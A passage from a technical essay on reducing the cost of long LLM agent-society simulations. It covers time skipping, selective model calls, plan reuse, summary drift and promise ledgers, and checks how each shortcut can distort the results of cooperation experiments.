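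The hardest part of skipping time is deciding what the agents did in the meantime. Suppose GovSim's lake is full on 1 June, and each of the five agents has announced a catch of 11 tons, slightly above the sustainable 10. If a rule repeats this catch every month, the lake holds 90 tons on 1 July, 70 on 1 August and 30 on 1 September. If the rule instead assumes that the agents notice the decline after June and cut their total catch to 45 tons a month, the lake holds 90 tons on 1 September. Both rules are plausible, but they put the agents in different situations when the simulation resumes.

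A language model can instead write a summary of the skipped summer, but it may invent a reconciliation or a quarrel that didn't result from the agents' decisions. To check whether this affects the outcome, the designer can generate several summaries from the same starting state and continue the run from each one. If later cooperation depends heavily on which summary the agents received, the result reflects the model that wrote the summaries as well as the agents.

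A skip is safest when agents have settled into a routine and nothing is about to disturb it. Piatti and colleagues let four agents establish sustainable fishing for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4, then reduced it over the following months after talking with the others. Skipping from month 4 to month 7 would have been unsafe because the designer would have had to decide in advance whether the others would persuade the newcomer.

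### Jumping ahead from a measured trend

Coarse projective integration bases the jump on a measured trend. It comes from equation-free modelling, a group of methods for systems in which researchers can simulate individuals but have no equation for the population. The designer runs the individuals in full detail for a short burst and measures some aggregate quantity M, such as the cooperation rate. If the burst lasts b weeks and M is changing by s per week at its end, a jump of J weeks gives

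M(t + b + J) ≈ M(t + b) + J × s.

The designer then builds a new set of individuals that matches the predicted M and starts the next burst. *Data-driven spatio-temporal modelling of glioblastoma* (2022), which describes the method's use in a tumour model, divides the cycle into four phases: lifting (building the individuals), simulation, restriction (measuring the aggregate) and extrapolation.

*Projective and Coarse Projective Integration for Problems with Continuous Symmetries* explains that the saving depends on the ratio of burst length to jump length. Bursts of 4 weeks with jumps of 22 weeks would reduce a year to 8 weeks of detailed simulation, a saving of 85%. But the method normally averages each burst over many copies of the population to obtain a reliable trend. With five copies, the same year would require 40 weeks of simulation, reducing the saving to 23%.

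The trend is especially hard to estimate in small societies. Suppose five agents each make one decision a week and cooperate about 80% of the time. Comparing the first two weeks of a burst with the last two gives a weekly trend with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, assuming independent decisions. Over a 22-week jump, the error grows to almost 200 points, twice the range of a cooperation rate. With 100 agents it is still 44 points. The method looks more practical for quantities that change smoothly, such as a resource stock, than for cooperation rates in groups of this size.

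It also requires the finer details of the population to quickly come to depend on a few aggregate quantities, according to *Tasks Makyth Models* (2023), a study of tipping points in agent-based models. This is plausible for cells that move about at random. But when an agent remembers a betrayal from two years ago, that memory may never become predictable from the aggregate quantities, and it may be exactly what matters in a cooperation experiment.

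Sudden breakdowns cause a different problem because they are hard to predict from the recent trend. Suppose the five agents keep taking 55 tons a month from a full lake. After one simulated month, the stock has fallen from 100 tons to 90. Projecting this loss over the next three months predicts a stock of 60 tons, but the lake is empty by then because each month's shortfall also reduces the next month's growth. The projection is least accurate near collapse, which is the event that experiments on institutional decay are meant to observe.

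### Why there is no single way to rebuild the agents

After the jump, the designer knows a few aggregate numbers and has to reconstruct individual agents from them, but many different societies fit the same numbers. Five agents have 20 one-way relationships, since each has an attitude to four others. If 8 of the 20 are hostile, there are 125,970 possible combinations of hostile relationships. Everyone might distrust the same two agents, in which case expelling them could restore cooperation, or the hostility might be spread across the whole group, where no expulsion would help. Each agent's written memories add more possibilities.

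The problem exists even with much simpler agents. *Noise reduction in coarse bifurcation analysis of stochastic agent-based models* (2014), which studies consumers who become locked into a product, describes two methods for rebuilding a population from one aggregate state. The simple method draws individuals at random, but it can't always reproduce the required average exactly. For example, a group of five agents who either cooperate or defect can have a cooperation rate of 60% or 80% but not 63%. The other method attaches weights to the simulated copies.

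A rebuilt population may also be in a state that the original would never have reached. *Equation-free modeling of evolving diseases* suggests first running a short simulation that holds the aggregate at its predicted value while the other details settle. In a fishery simulation, this could mean holding the fish stock constant while the agents talk and adjust. That would help with expectations based on recent events, but it could not recreate a specific old betrayal.

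Another option is to keep the agents and memories from the end of the last burst and change only the stock and the date. The agents' relationships then come from the simulation, but are 22 weeks out of date. Whichever method a designer chooses, it is worth rebuilding the society in at least two ways from the same aggregate and running a burst from each. If cooperation develops differently, the aggregate is missing something that matters, and the designer should either track it too or stop skipping time.

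### Halving the step

The basic check on both compression and jumping is to halve the step and see whether this changes the observable, the quantity the experiment reports. In the overfished lake, simulating one month and projecting the next three predicts 60 tons. Halving the step, so that the designer simulates one month and projects one, then repeats this, predicts 20 tons. Simulating all four months gives zero. Even without the full simulation, the designer could tell from the drop from 60 to 20 that the original step was too long.

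The two versions should differ only in step length, which means converting the growth rates, probabilities and memory limits as before, and deciding how much conversation agents have per simulated month. When Luo divided Agentopia's days into four blocks, the agents also had more chances to act, and each version was run only once, so Luo drew no causal conclusion from the difference.

Results vary even when nothing changes, so each version needs repeated runs. The designer should compare how much the observable changes with the noise floor, which is the difference between repeated full-fidelity runs under identical conditions. This can take many runs. With 15 runs per version, as in GovSim, a survival rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so two versions would have to differ by roughly 36 points before the difference stood out clearly from chance. A continuous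 observable, such as the remaining stock or the average catch, may need fewer runs.

Rerunning a simulation with half the step length takes about twice as much compute as the original run when history is capped, so the check may have to use a shorter stretch that contains the kind of event under study. Testing only a quiet first year would provide little evidence of how the step length affects a conflict in year four.

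An unchanged result can also mislead if both steps are too long. In the locked prisoner's dilemma with d = 0.9, dᵏ is 0.06 for half-yearly steps and 0.25 for quarterly steps. Both are below 0.5, so players who follow the theory defect in both versions and the check appears to succeed. Shortening the step to six and a half weeks raises dᵏ to 0.504 and makes cooperation stable again. Before running the check, a designer should therefore calculate the step length at which any known threshold falls and test steps on both sides of it.

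## Calling the language model only at important decisions

Selective invocation keeps the time step short but calls the model only when a trigger fires. A longer step, by contrast, removes decisions from eventful weeks as well as quiet ones. Suppose ten pairs of agents meet weekly for ten years. If the model makes every decision, the run needs 10,400 calls. If triggers fire 40 times per pair, it needs 400, or 96% fewer. Token use falls somewhat less, because an agent that has been inactive for months needs a longer prompt to catch up.

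An agent in such a run can still respond to a betrayal within a week, but only if the betrayal sets off a trigger. With quarterly steps, it could not respond that quickly.

### Event queues

Such a simulation usually uses an event queue. The program keeps a list of time-stamped events instead of visiting every agent at every step. It takes out the earliest event, moves the clock to that time and works out the consequences, which may include calling an agent. The agent's answer then adds new events to the queue.

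For example, an agent might leave at six in the morning for a ten-hour fishing trip. The program queues its return for four in the afternoon and doesn't call the language model before then unless another event, such as a radio message, reaches the agent first. Until then the agent keeps fishing by default, and ordinary code updates the fish stock and the agent's hunger for the hours that have passed.

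*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* describes the Light Society simulator, which sorts events in a queue by time, then priority, then sequence number. Events with the same time and priority leave the queue together, and the simulator processes those of the same type as a batch. Between events, separate operations change agents and their environment, for instance by letting memories fade.

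In one Light Society experiment, 1,000 agents discuss a topic for 20 days, with ten time slots a day. Two agents speak in each slot, and all their neighbours in the network receive a "heard" event, which triggers a language model call to update their opinions. At the end of each day, only agents that heard something reflect on it. With six neighbours per agent, the run requires roughly 2,400 opinion updates and at most as many reflections. Calling the model for every agent in every slot would take 200,000 calls.

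*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a public online society of tens of thousands of agents. Game time is continuous, and each agent makes decisions at its own times rather than at a common step. An agent commits to an action with a set duration, such as working or sleeping, and decides again when the action finishes or fails, or when something else triggers replanning. Each action changes the agent's own state and the shared world, including market prices, but other agents' states don't change until they next act.

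The world changes between an agent's decisions, so a plan may be impossible by the time the agent tries to carry it out. AIvilization therefore checks planned actions against the platform's rules and tries simple repairs first, such as inserting a meal, reducing a trade or obtaining a missing material. If these fail, a second stage looks for a small change to the plan based on the agent's recent successes and failures. The agent replans from the top only after repeated failures or a major change in the world.

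### What wakes an agent

The simplest trigger is a fixed probability that an agent is active. The social-media simulation *OASIS* (2024) gives each agent 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day. *Y Social* (2024) sets the share of agents active in each hour based on a year of activity on the social network Bluesky. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) gave each agent a 1% chance of being active in every three-minute step. It kept this rate the same in all conditions so that differences in how often agents were active could not explain differences in engagement.

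Random activation doesn't favour any kind of event, but it slows agents' reactions. If an agent has a 1% chance of being activated at each three-minute step, it waits five hours on average for its next turn. In the weekly prisoner's dilemma with d = 0.9, permanent retaliation deters defection only if the victim's chance of being activated in any given week is at least (1 − d)/d, or about 11%.

Rule-based events wake an agent when a condition written in code holds, such as a missed payment or a catch above the quota. In the two-agent bargaining simulator of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), each offer or rejection becomes an observation for the other agent, which then replies. If one agent rejects an offer and makes a new one at the same moment, the other receives both in a single observation, which saves a call. *VirtLab* (2025), a simulator of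 teams, lets agents choose whether to listen to a message or ignore it and continue what they were doing. Asking the model whether to respond takes a call, but the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which messages matter.

Fan and colleagues list five kinds of signal that lead to repairs or replanning in AIvilization. Four of them concern whether an action is possible: the agent lacks resources, is too tired or hungry, isn't eligible, or has planned steps in the wrong order. A partner's broken promise often leaves the next action possible, so it may not trigger any of these four. Only the fifth signal, a shift in the environment, includes changes in an agent's "social state", so a designer who adapted this system for a cooperation experiment would need to define that signal carefully.

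A program can also compare an agent's current observations with its earlier ones and call the model only if something has changed. *WhatIf* (2026), which simulates crowds moving towards exits, does this for individuals and groups. If a group's discussion goes on too long, the program imposes a destination based on earlier votes or sends the group to the nearest exit. Designers should log these choices separately, because the program made them even though a change had triggered a call to the model.

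A trigger based on the size of a change can miss gradual changes. Suppose the program calls an agent when the fish stock changes by at least 5 tons, and the stock falls by 2 tons a month. If the program compares each month with the previous one, the trigger never fires, even as the lake empties. If it compares the stock with the level at the agent's last call, the trigger fires every third month.

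The remaining option is to use a small model to select which decisions to send to the large one. *Reimagining Generative Agents* (Jeong, 2024) describes a method by Ramírez and colleagues that trains a small model on the large model's answers. The small model passes a question on when its two most likely answers have similar probabilities, or when its answer differs from those of earlier versions of itself. Jeong judged this unsuitable for a simulated town, where most prompts are open-ended and answers are hard to compare. It should be easier to apply to a game with two moves, cooperate and defect. But selecting decisions by the small model's uncertainty can miss important ones, because the small model may assign a high probability to continued cooperation in a week when the large model would have defected.

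### Reusing stored plans

When a trigger doesn't call the model, the program needs another way to choose the agent's action. *Affordable Generative Agents* tested the use of stored plans for this in Smallville in 2024, with GPT-3.5-Turbo. When an agent makes a plan, the program compares the plan's description with those of stored plans. If the similarity score is above 0.97 and the objects the stored plan needs are present and in the right state, the agent repeats the stored actions. For example, one agent's plan to wake up and complete his morning routine matched an earlier plan to wake up and get ready for the day. If nothing matches, the model generates new actions, which the program stores if they succeed.

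With compressed memories added, token use fell to 31.1% of the original in the three-person town and 42.7% in the 25-person town. The reduction was smaller in the larger town because more people meant more conversations, reactions and reflections, and the method left reactions and reflections unchanged. In VirtualHome, a simulated home with a single agent, token use fell to 3.4%. These comparisons began only after several earlier runs had filled the store with plans, so a single run starting from an empty store would save less.

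The agents seemed about as believable as before. GPT-4 rated how human their behavior looked on a five-point scale. Their activities scored 3.21 with the savings and 3.13 without them, and their conversations scored 4.01 and 3.97. News of a Valentine's Day party also spread to a similar extent, reaching 12 to 17 agents, compared with 13 in the original simulation.

These measures might not reveal a change in cooperation. An agent that keeps having lunch with someone who cheated it may still look human. Before reusing a plan, the program checks objects, so a plan made before a quarrel could still pass afterwards if the table and plates are in place. In a cooperation experiment, the check should also cover the relationship, for example by blocking reuse if either partner has broken an agreement since the program stored the plan.

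Jeong's results give a more specific reason for caution. Reusing stored answers cut the cost of a 15-day simulation by 80.3%. GPT-4o ranked the reused answers against the model's real answers and against answers picked at random from those the same agent had given to the same type of prompt. For short, simple prompts, the reused answers scored about 11% below the real ones. For three groups of complex prompts with a lot of background information, they were no better than the random answers. An agent deciding whether to forgive a partner depends on this kind of background information.

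### Savings from idle agents

Experiments often call the model selectively and also shorten its prompts, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributes. Dubey (2026) tries to separate the two in *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination*. The system places the agents around a circle in the order they depend on one another's work. A signal sweeps around the circle and activates the agents near it, while the others receive only a compressed summary.

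With six agents writing code, this method used 34.8% fewer tokens than a system in which every agent was always active. Dubey attributes 20.3 percentage points of this saving to leaving agents idle and 14.5 to compressing context. A small network trained to choose the active agents at each step saved 29.2%, but the agents solved fewer tasks, 89.6% compared with 93.8%.

The split is uncertain, because when Dubey turned compression off and kept the schedule, the saving was 16.2 points, not 20.3. The paper's cost formula implies that this saving should have been close to zero. The tasks also differ from those in cooperation experiments, because agents writing a program together share a goal and have no reason to betray one another. In a test where five agents debated questions freely, the total saving was only 14.2%. We can infer little from these figures about a society with an event queue,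 since Dubey's idle agents still read summaries, whereas a sleeping agent reads nothing until it wakes.

### How triggers change behaviour

The most common default is to repeat the last action, which makes any existing pattern more stable because pairs keep cooperating or feuding until a trigger fires. Averages can obscure the default's effect. In the ten-year example, 96% of decisions come from the default. If the default is always to cooperate, the overall cooperation rate is 97% even when the model cooperates in only a quarter of its calls. Designers should therefore report the cooperation rate in model calls separately from the overall rate, and look for long stretches of identical moves that end exactly when a trigger fires.

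Light Society's discussion experiment shows how the trigger for calling the model can affect the stability of agents' opinions. In networks with about six neighbours per agent, at most 120 of the 1,000 agents can hear anything on a typical day, and the rest have no chance to change their minds. Differences of opinion stayed wide in these sparse networks and narrowed in networks with about 54 neighbours per agent. Hearing more views may well bring opinions closer, but agents in the denser networks also had about nine times as many chances to change theirs. Lasting disagreement in the sparse networks is therefore weak evidence that agents resisted changing their minds.

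Triggers based on events can also miss decisions that no event provokes. For example, an agent called after a long quiet period might have chosen to exploit a partner who had stopped checking. Two agents who have quarrelled and now avoid each other produce no events, so the program never calls the model to decide whether either should make peace. Limits on how often agents may react cause similar problems. Jeong points out that a rule allowing one reaction every 30 minutes could make an agent ignore a house fire because it had just changed its plans. One remedy is to let the agent end each call by choosing when to reconsider, and to add a few calls at random times.

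When one event wakes many agents at once, they may all overreact. Suppose five fishers each take 11 tons a month from a lake that can sustain 50, and they all receive a warning that the total is 5 tons too high. If each decides to cut the whole 5 tons, the catch falls to 30 tons. If they decide in turn and can see the earlier choices, the first cuts its catch to 6 tons, and the others can stay at 11. The overreaction is an artifact that appears as sudden swings just after shared events. A designer can test for it by adding short random delays to the wake-ups, although some synchrony is realistic when people hear the same broadcast. The reporting standard *ODD+LLM* (2026) asks authors to state how long a step lasts, who acts when, and whether agents act simultaneously, in sequence or asynchronously.

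The hardest artifact to notice arises when experimenters choose triggers to fit their theory of what matters. If the program calls the model only after a quota breach, the experiment can show agents retaliating over quotas but not over insults or unequal wealth. A finding that quota breaches cause institutions to collapse would then partly reflect the trigger. Experimenters can test for this by repeating the run with different triggers that produce about the same number of calls and checking whether the apparent cause of collapse changes.

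### Auditing the skipped decisions

A random audit checks how often the model would have disagreed with the default. The program picks skipped decisions at random, builds the prompt the agent would have received at that moment, and calls the model. It records whether the model's answer differs from the default, then discards the answer so the run continues as before.

Suppose the designer audits 200 of the 10,000 skipped decisions in the ten-year example and finds none that the model would have changed. The 95% upper bound on the share it would have changed is still about 1.5%, or 150 of the 10,000. If the true share were p, the chance of finding no changes in 200 audits would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. When no changes are found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits. If two of the 200 answers had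 differed, the estimate would be 1% and the upper bound about 3.1%.

The 200 extra calls bring the total from 400 to 600, still far below 10,400. But a random sample may contain few of the decisions that matter most. If 2% of the skipped decisions come soon after a conflict, 200 audits will include only about four of them. The designer can audit more of these decisions, then weight the results by how common each kind of decision is in the run.

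Some answers will change because the model can respond differently to the same prompt. These changes still count, because a full-fidelity run would contain the same random variation and the default removes it. To estimate how much of the difference is random, the designer can repeat some of the triggered calls and count how often the answer changes.

### Why one altered decision can matter

Even an upper bound of 1.5% on altered decisions leaves room for a large error, because under permanent retaliation a single defection ends cooperation. Suppose the rate is 1.5% and every altered decision is a defection that the default replaced with cooperation. Each pair has 1,000 skipped decisions, and the first altered one comes after about 67 on average, or roughly 35 weeks. In a full-fidelity run, a typical pair would then stop cooperating within the first year, while in the shortened run it could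 cooperate for ten years.

More forgiving agents would limit the damage. If partners always cooperated again after one round of retaliation, 150 altered decisions would cause about 150 further defections, and the cooperation rate would fall by only about three percentage points. So the same audit result can be reassuring in one experiment and almost useless in another, depending on how agents respond to a defection.

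More audits can't solve the problem under permanent retaliation. To keep the chance of any altered decision per pair below 5%, the rate of altered decisions would have to be about 0.005%. Showing this would take around 58,000 audits with no changes, more than five times as many calls as running the whole simulation without the shortcut. It takes fewer calls to pick a few skipped decisions where the model's answer did differ from the shortcut's, put that answer into the run, and see whether cooperation recovers.

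## Summarising a long history

Summarising an agent's history reduces how much the language model reads at each call, whereas selective invocation reduces the number of calls. Unlike a cap on history, summarising does not drop old events entirely.

Each time a model rewrites a summary, it may lose or change something, and the next rewrite starts from the new version. The cumulative change is called summary drift. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a "sanitized, generic version of history". Cooperation often depends on the details this version leaves out, such as who broke which promise and whether they made amends.

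### Three ways to keep a history

A rolling summary gives each agent one text of limited length. After every step, the harness sends the model the current summary and the new events, asks for a new summary within the limit, and discards the old summary and the events. If each step simulates a week, an event from week 1 goes through 52 rewrites in a simulated year.

A hierarchical summary keeps recent events in full in its top layer. When a week becomes too old for that layer, the model condenses it into a short entry. Once several short entries accumulate, the model condenses them into one even shorter entry. The harness doesn't change entries at other times, so how many times the model rewrites an event depends on the number of layers, not the length of the run.

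The third procedure stores every event in its original wording, outside the prompt. Before each decision, the harness searches this log for entries related to the current situation and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The model never rewrites the entries, but the agent has access only to those the search finds.

Frequent rewriting is also expensive, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. Suppose the agent that makes 5,000 calls rewrites a 2,000-token summary after every call. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, the rewrites cost about $14, compared with $6 for reading the decision prompts. Condensing ten entries at a time into 200 tokens would cost about 30 cents over the whole run.

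### A simulated year on one graphics card

Luo's small port of Agentopia uses a hierarchical summary. In the original, agents see their recent weekly diaries and keep their own notes, so an older event leaves the prompt unless the agent wrote it down. Luo's port records older events automatically. Each agent's prompt draws on full event logs for the last five weeks, summaries of about 200 words for older weeks, and milestones of about 50 words that condense blocks of those summaries. The same 8-billion-parameter model plays all five agents and writes all their summaries.

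Layers slow a prompt's growth but don't stop it, because new entries keep arriving. Two of Luo's three runs reached 52 weeks, but the third stopped after 50 when its prompt reached the server's limit of 24,576 tokens. A designer therefore needs a maximum size for each layer as well as a rule for condensing it.

The agents often repeated themselves. Among records of solo activities with no missing fields, 14% to 18% duplicated another record by the same agent, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. Another 4% to 6% closely matched something from the previous eight weeks. In early tests, the agents' weekly reflections began repeating word for word after three to five weeks. This stopped in later short tests, after Luo randomised the review questions.

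Repetition is a problem in cooperation experiments because an agent that copies last week's friendly plan from its prompt looks like a loyal partner. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), a company paper on simulated characters, describes a loop in which generated events become summaries and the summaries pull new events back towards old patterns. In a 40-day test of eight models, 95% to 98% of action categories were repeats within a rolling five-day window. The test doesn't isolate the effect of summaries, since models also favour familiar actions for other reasons.

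Luo's ten-week test of four-block days produced 2.72 times as many records. Exact duplicates fell from 57.6% to 10.1%, but more records had missing fields. Luo ran each version only once and didn't fix the random seed, so the test can't show that finer time steps made the agents' behaviour more varied.

Luo also cautions that although the program produced a summary for every week that should have had one, this doesn't establish that agents recalled the contents or acted on them. A run with layered memory switched off also completed 52 weeks. One agent's summary for week 40 mentions conversations that led to a promised visit. Researchers studying cooperation would need to know whether that promise was carried into a milestone and whether the agent kept it, but Luo's measurements don't cover either question.

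### The arithmetic of loss

Suppose each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The fact then survives n rewrites with probability 0.98ⁿ. For a rolling summary rewritten weekly for a year, that probability is 0.98⁵², or about 0.35. For a fact that passes through three layers of a hierarchical summary, it is 0.98³, or about 0.94. Events in Luo's port go through only two rewrites, from log to summary and from summary to milestone, so their probability of survival would be 0.98², or about 0.96.

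The gap widens over longer runs. After ten years of weekly rewrites, the rolling summary has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of still containing the fact, while the three layers have a 94% chance. For the fact to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years in the rolling summary, each rewrite would need a 99.98% chance of keeping it.

But 0.98 is too high for a layer that condenses heavily. Luo's runs produced 695 weekly summaries and 90 milestones, or nearly eight summaries per milestone. If the milestones cover most of the summaries, each one reduces about 1,500 words to 50. Suppose those eight summaries contain 40 facts worth keeping and a milestone has room for five. The average fact has a one in eight chance of surviving that step, however carefully the model chooses. A designer should measure the survival rate at each layer separately.

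A value of 0.98 is realistic for rolling summaries. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested simulated personal assistants over 50 conversation sessions totalling about 122,000 tokens. Users mentioned facts such as a library membership number in the first eight sessions, and the researchers later checked whether each fact was still in the assistant's memory. Summaries could use about 2% as many words as the history they replaced. The table shows the share of facts missing after 50 sessions.

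| How the assistant kept its history | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling summary | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session in full, rolling summary of the rest | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Notes that the model adds, edits and deletes one by one | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Raw logs with retrieval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the losses in the first row were spread evenly over about 46 rewrites, each rewrite would keep a given fact with a probability between 0.955 and 0.995. Newer models don't always summarise better, since Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more than Haiku 4.5. None of the four procedures has layers like Luo's, so the table doesn't show how well a hierarchical summary would have done.

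Raw logs preserved everything, but assistants that searched them still gave wrong answers. With GPT-6 Luna, accuracy on these facts fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50, compared with 94% when the prompt contained the whole history and 87% with individually edited notes. As similar entries accumulated, the search more often returned facts about other people, and the assistant gave a neighbour's or colleague's details as the user's. In a society of agents, the same error could make an agent punish the wrong partner.

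### Why real errors are not independent

Multiplying probabilities gives the right average number of surviving facts even if facts disappear together, but the number each agent keeps varies much more. If each of 100 facts in a summary has its own 2% chance of disappearing at every rewrite, almost every agent has between 25 and 45 facts left after 52 rewrites. If each rewrite instead has a 2% chance of erasing the whole summary, the average is still 35, but about a third of the agents keep all 100 facts and the rest have none.

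A single rewrite can erase most of an agent's accumulated notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its accumulated advice after every task. At step 60 the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the model's 63.7% without any advice. The paper calls this context collapse. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

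A summary can also lose several facts together because of where they sit in the text. In GPT-6 Luna's rolling summary, the user's favourite cosmetics brand moved from 40% of the way through the text at session 8 to 93% at session 30. The next rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the harness cut text from the end, including the brand. A harness like this could remove all of an agent's oldest grievances in the same week.

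The spread of results also suggests that facts were lost in clusters. Each of Zhu and colleagues' test histories had eight sampled facts. If GPT-6 Luna's rolling summary lost each fact independently of the others, the share lost should have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between histories. The actual figure was 30, although differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap.

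Good results in a short pilot may be weak evidence of how agents will perform in a longer run. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested agents on tasks whose true state was known at every step. Near a critical level of difficulty, adding a single step could turn consistent success into failure. The agents lost track of the world's state before they began to choose invalid actions.

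### What repeated rewriting adds and changes

The arithmetic so far treats a fact as either present or missing, but rewriting can also replace it with something false. Several studies have had language models play telephone, the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate 150 documents from each of three collections into another language and back 100 times. In one original news report, a lorry driver was fined for losing a load of stone slabs, which wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined for dropping a rock. After 50, the bus had become the victim, struck by the rock and given $50,000 in compensation.

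With two models and four intermediate languages, only about 5% of the statements in the text still agreed with the original after ten rounds of translation, and 4% after 100. Most of the damage happened early, so the loss rate was not constant. Translating through French did much less damage. Stricter instructions and a temperature near zero, which makes the model almost always choose its most likely wording, also greatly reduced the damage. At that temperature, accuracy dipped slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady.

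Mohamed and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on translation, which has no word limit, so their rates don't carry over to summaries by current models. The steady result at low temperature may not carry over either, because a rolling summary takes in new events at every step and never reaches a final wording that the model can reproduce.

Newer models also misattribute facts when they summarise. In one of Zhu and colleagues' histories, the user's budgeting app worked with one bank and an acquaintance's app worked with another. GPT-6 Luna's rolling summary omitted the user's bank, kept the acquaintance's, and recorded the acquaintance's app as one the user was looking into. When asked about the user's own app, the assistant named the acquaintance's bank. In a cooperation experiment, the same kind of error would give one agent a bad reputation for promises that another agent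 broke.

Rewriting can also change the strength of a claim. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative example, not a measurement, of how a user's preference could grow more intense with each summary. The paper proposes estimating drift by converting the memory and a reference record into numerical representations of their meaning and measuring the distance between them. This may miss the changes that matter most in a cooperation experiment, because "Ana cheated Ben" and "Ben cheated Ana" contain the same words and have similar representations.

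### How drift changes cooperation

If a summary omits a betrayal, the victim can appear to have forgiven it. Suppose agents retaliate permanently against anyone who betrays them, and each weekly update of a rolling summary keeps a given betrayal with probability 0.98. After 35 weeks, about half of the victims have no record of the betrayal and may start cooperating again. An experimenter who looked only at the moves would see a gradual reconciliation that no agent had chosen.

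The designer can test for this by changing how often the model rewrites the summary while agents still decide every week. If the model rewrites it every four weeks, the record of a betrayal is rewritten 13 times in a year. At the same rate of loss per rewrite, 77% of victims would still have that record after a year, compared with 35% under weekly rewrites. Larger batches may lose more per rewrite, so the real difference could be smaller. But if the speed of reconciliation changes with the rewriting schedule, at least part of the reconciliation is an artifact.

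Drift can also prolong a feud. If "Ben repaid late in March" becomes "Ben doesn't repay his debts", Ana has more reason to refuse him than the events gave her. Summaries can also omit small offences, since each may seem too minor to include. Li argues that weekly or yearly summaries can hide repeated small failures and unresolved decisions. An agent that arrives late to every shared task for a year might then have a clean record, although its partners would have lost patience if they had seen the pattern.

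Giving several agents the same summary also makes them agree about the past. Suppose Ana thinks Ben promised to repair her boat, while Ben thinks he only offered to try. A shared summary can include only one version, so the dispute disappears. Real conflicts often last because each side has its own account of who started them. As with a skipped stretch of time, each agent should have its own summary, containing only what it could have learned.

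Separate summaries may still be too alike if the same model writes all of them, as in Luo's port. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long a text was as it passed along a chain of models. Texts tended to drift towards certain states, called attractors, which depended partly on the model and its instructions. A summariser that tends towards a conciliatory tone could make every agent's history sound more conciliatory, and the society would then seem to develop a shared morality that actually came from the summariser.

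To test how much a result depends on the summariser, the designer can keep the agents the same, have a second model summarise the same logs, and compare the agents' next decisions. The summariser's instructions are worth varying too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which examines the validity of simulated societies, reran the telephone game with three different instructions: relay the message as accurately as possible, simply relay it, or relay it as inaccurately as possible. It used 20 texts, chains of 15 agents and five runs per text. The same design would work for a summariser, with "keep every broken promise" or "keep what matters" as the instruction.

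### Summarising from the originals

The simplest remedy is to keep the raw log on disk, where it uses no tokens, and write every summary directly from it. Errors in one summary then can't carry over into the next. To produce a yearly summary, the harness gives the model the year's original events instead of twelve monthly summaries. This uses more input tokens than condensing the monthly summaries, but only once per simulated year.

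*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote lessons from correct solutions to the puzzles. It still solved every puzzle after writing the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, but when it updated them after each puzzle, using the same solutions, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round.

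A further experiment separated the causes. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its lessons in place, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 70.0% when it could only add lessons and also couldn't see the earlier ones while writing. With the raw solutions and no lessons, accuracy was 76.6%. Most of the damage therefore came from rewriting old text or building on it, and a smaller part from condensing the solutions. A summariser that reads its own earlier account of a quarrel could be influenced in the same way, though social histories differ from lessons about puzzles.

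If the log is too long to reread, the harness can at least avoid rewriting everything at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues store advice as separate numbered items. The model proposes small changes, and ordinary code merges them. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for long-running agents, keeps the sources of its digests so that errors in a digest can be corrected. It can also restore facts it has retired as outdated.

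### A ledger for promises and debts

Some facts shouldn't depend on prose at all. A ledger is a table, maintained by ordinary code, that records each promise, debt and sanction with its current status. For example:

| Who owes whom | What | Due | Status | Known to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben owes Ana | 3 tons of fish | Week 9 | Unpaid | Ana, Ben | Log, week 6 |
| Cleo owes Ben | Help with nets | Week 11 | Done in week 12 | Ben, Cleo, Dan | Log, week 8 |

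Before each decision, the program adds to the prompt the rows the agent knows about that involve the agents it is dealing with. When Ben delivers the fish, the program updates the status. This avoids a weakness of retrieval, which can find the original debt and miss the repayment. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, assistants with raw logs gave an outdated answer for more than half of the facts that had changed repeatedly.

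The program should do the counting as well. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna how many values a changing fact had taken so far, with the complete history in its prompt. It answered correctly 92% of the time when there had been six values, but 17% with 20 and 6% with 30. When an agent is deciding whether to trust a partner with a long record, the program should therefore give it the number of broken promises from the ledger.

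A ledger creates artifacts of its own. It gives agents perfect records of obligations that people might forget, and a column headed "Unpaid" may encourage agents to treat friends like debtors. It also leaves out whether an apology seemed sincere. If agents make promises in free conversation, a model has to identify each promise before the program can record it, and the model will miss some. The designer can check a sample of conversations by hand for missed promises and run a few simulations without the ledger to see whether the cooperation rate changes.

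### Quizzing the agents

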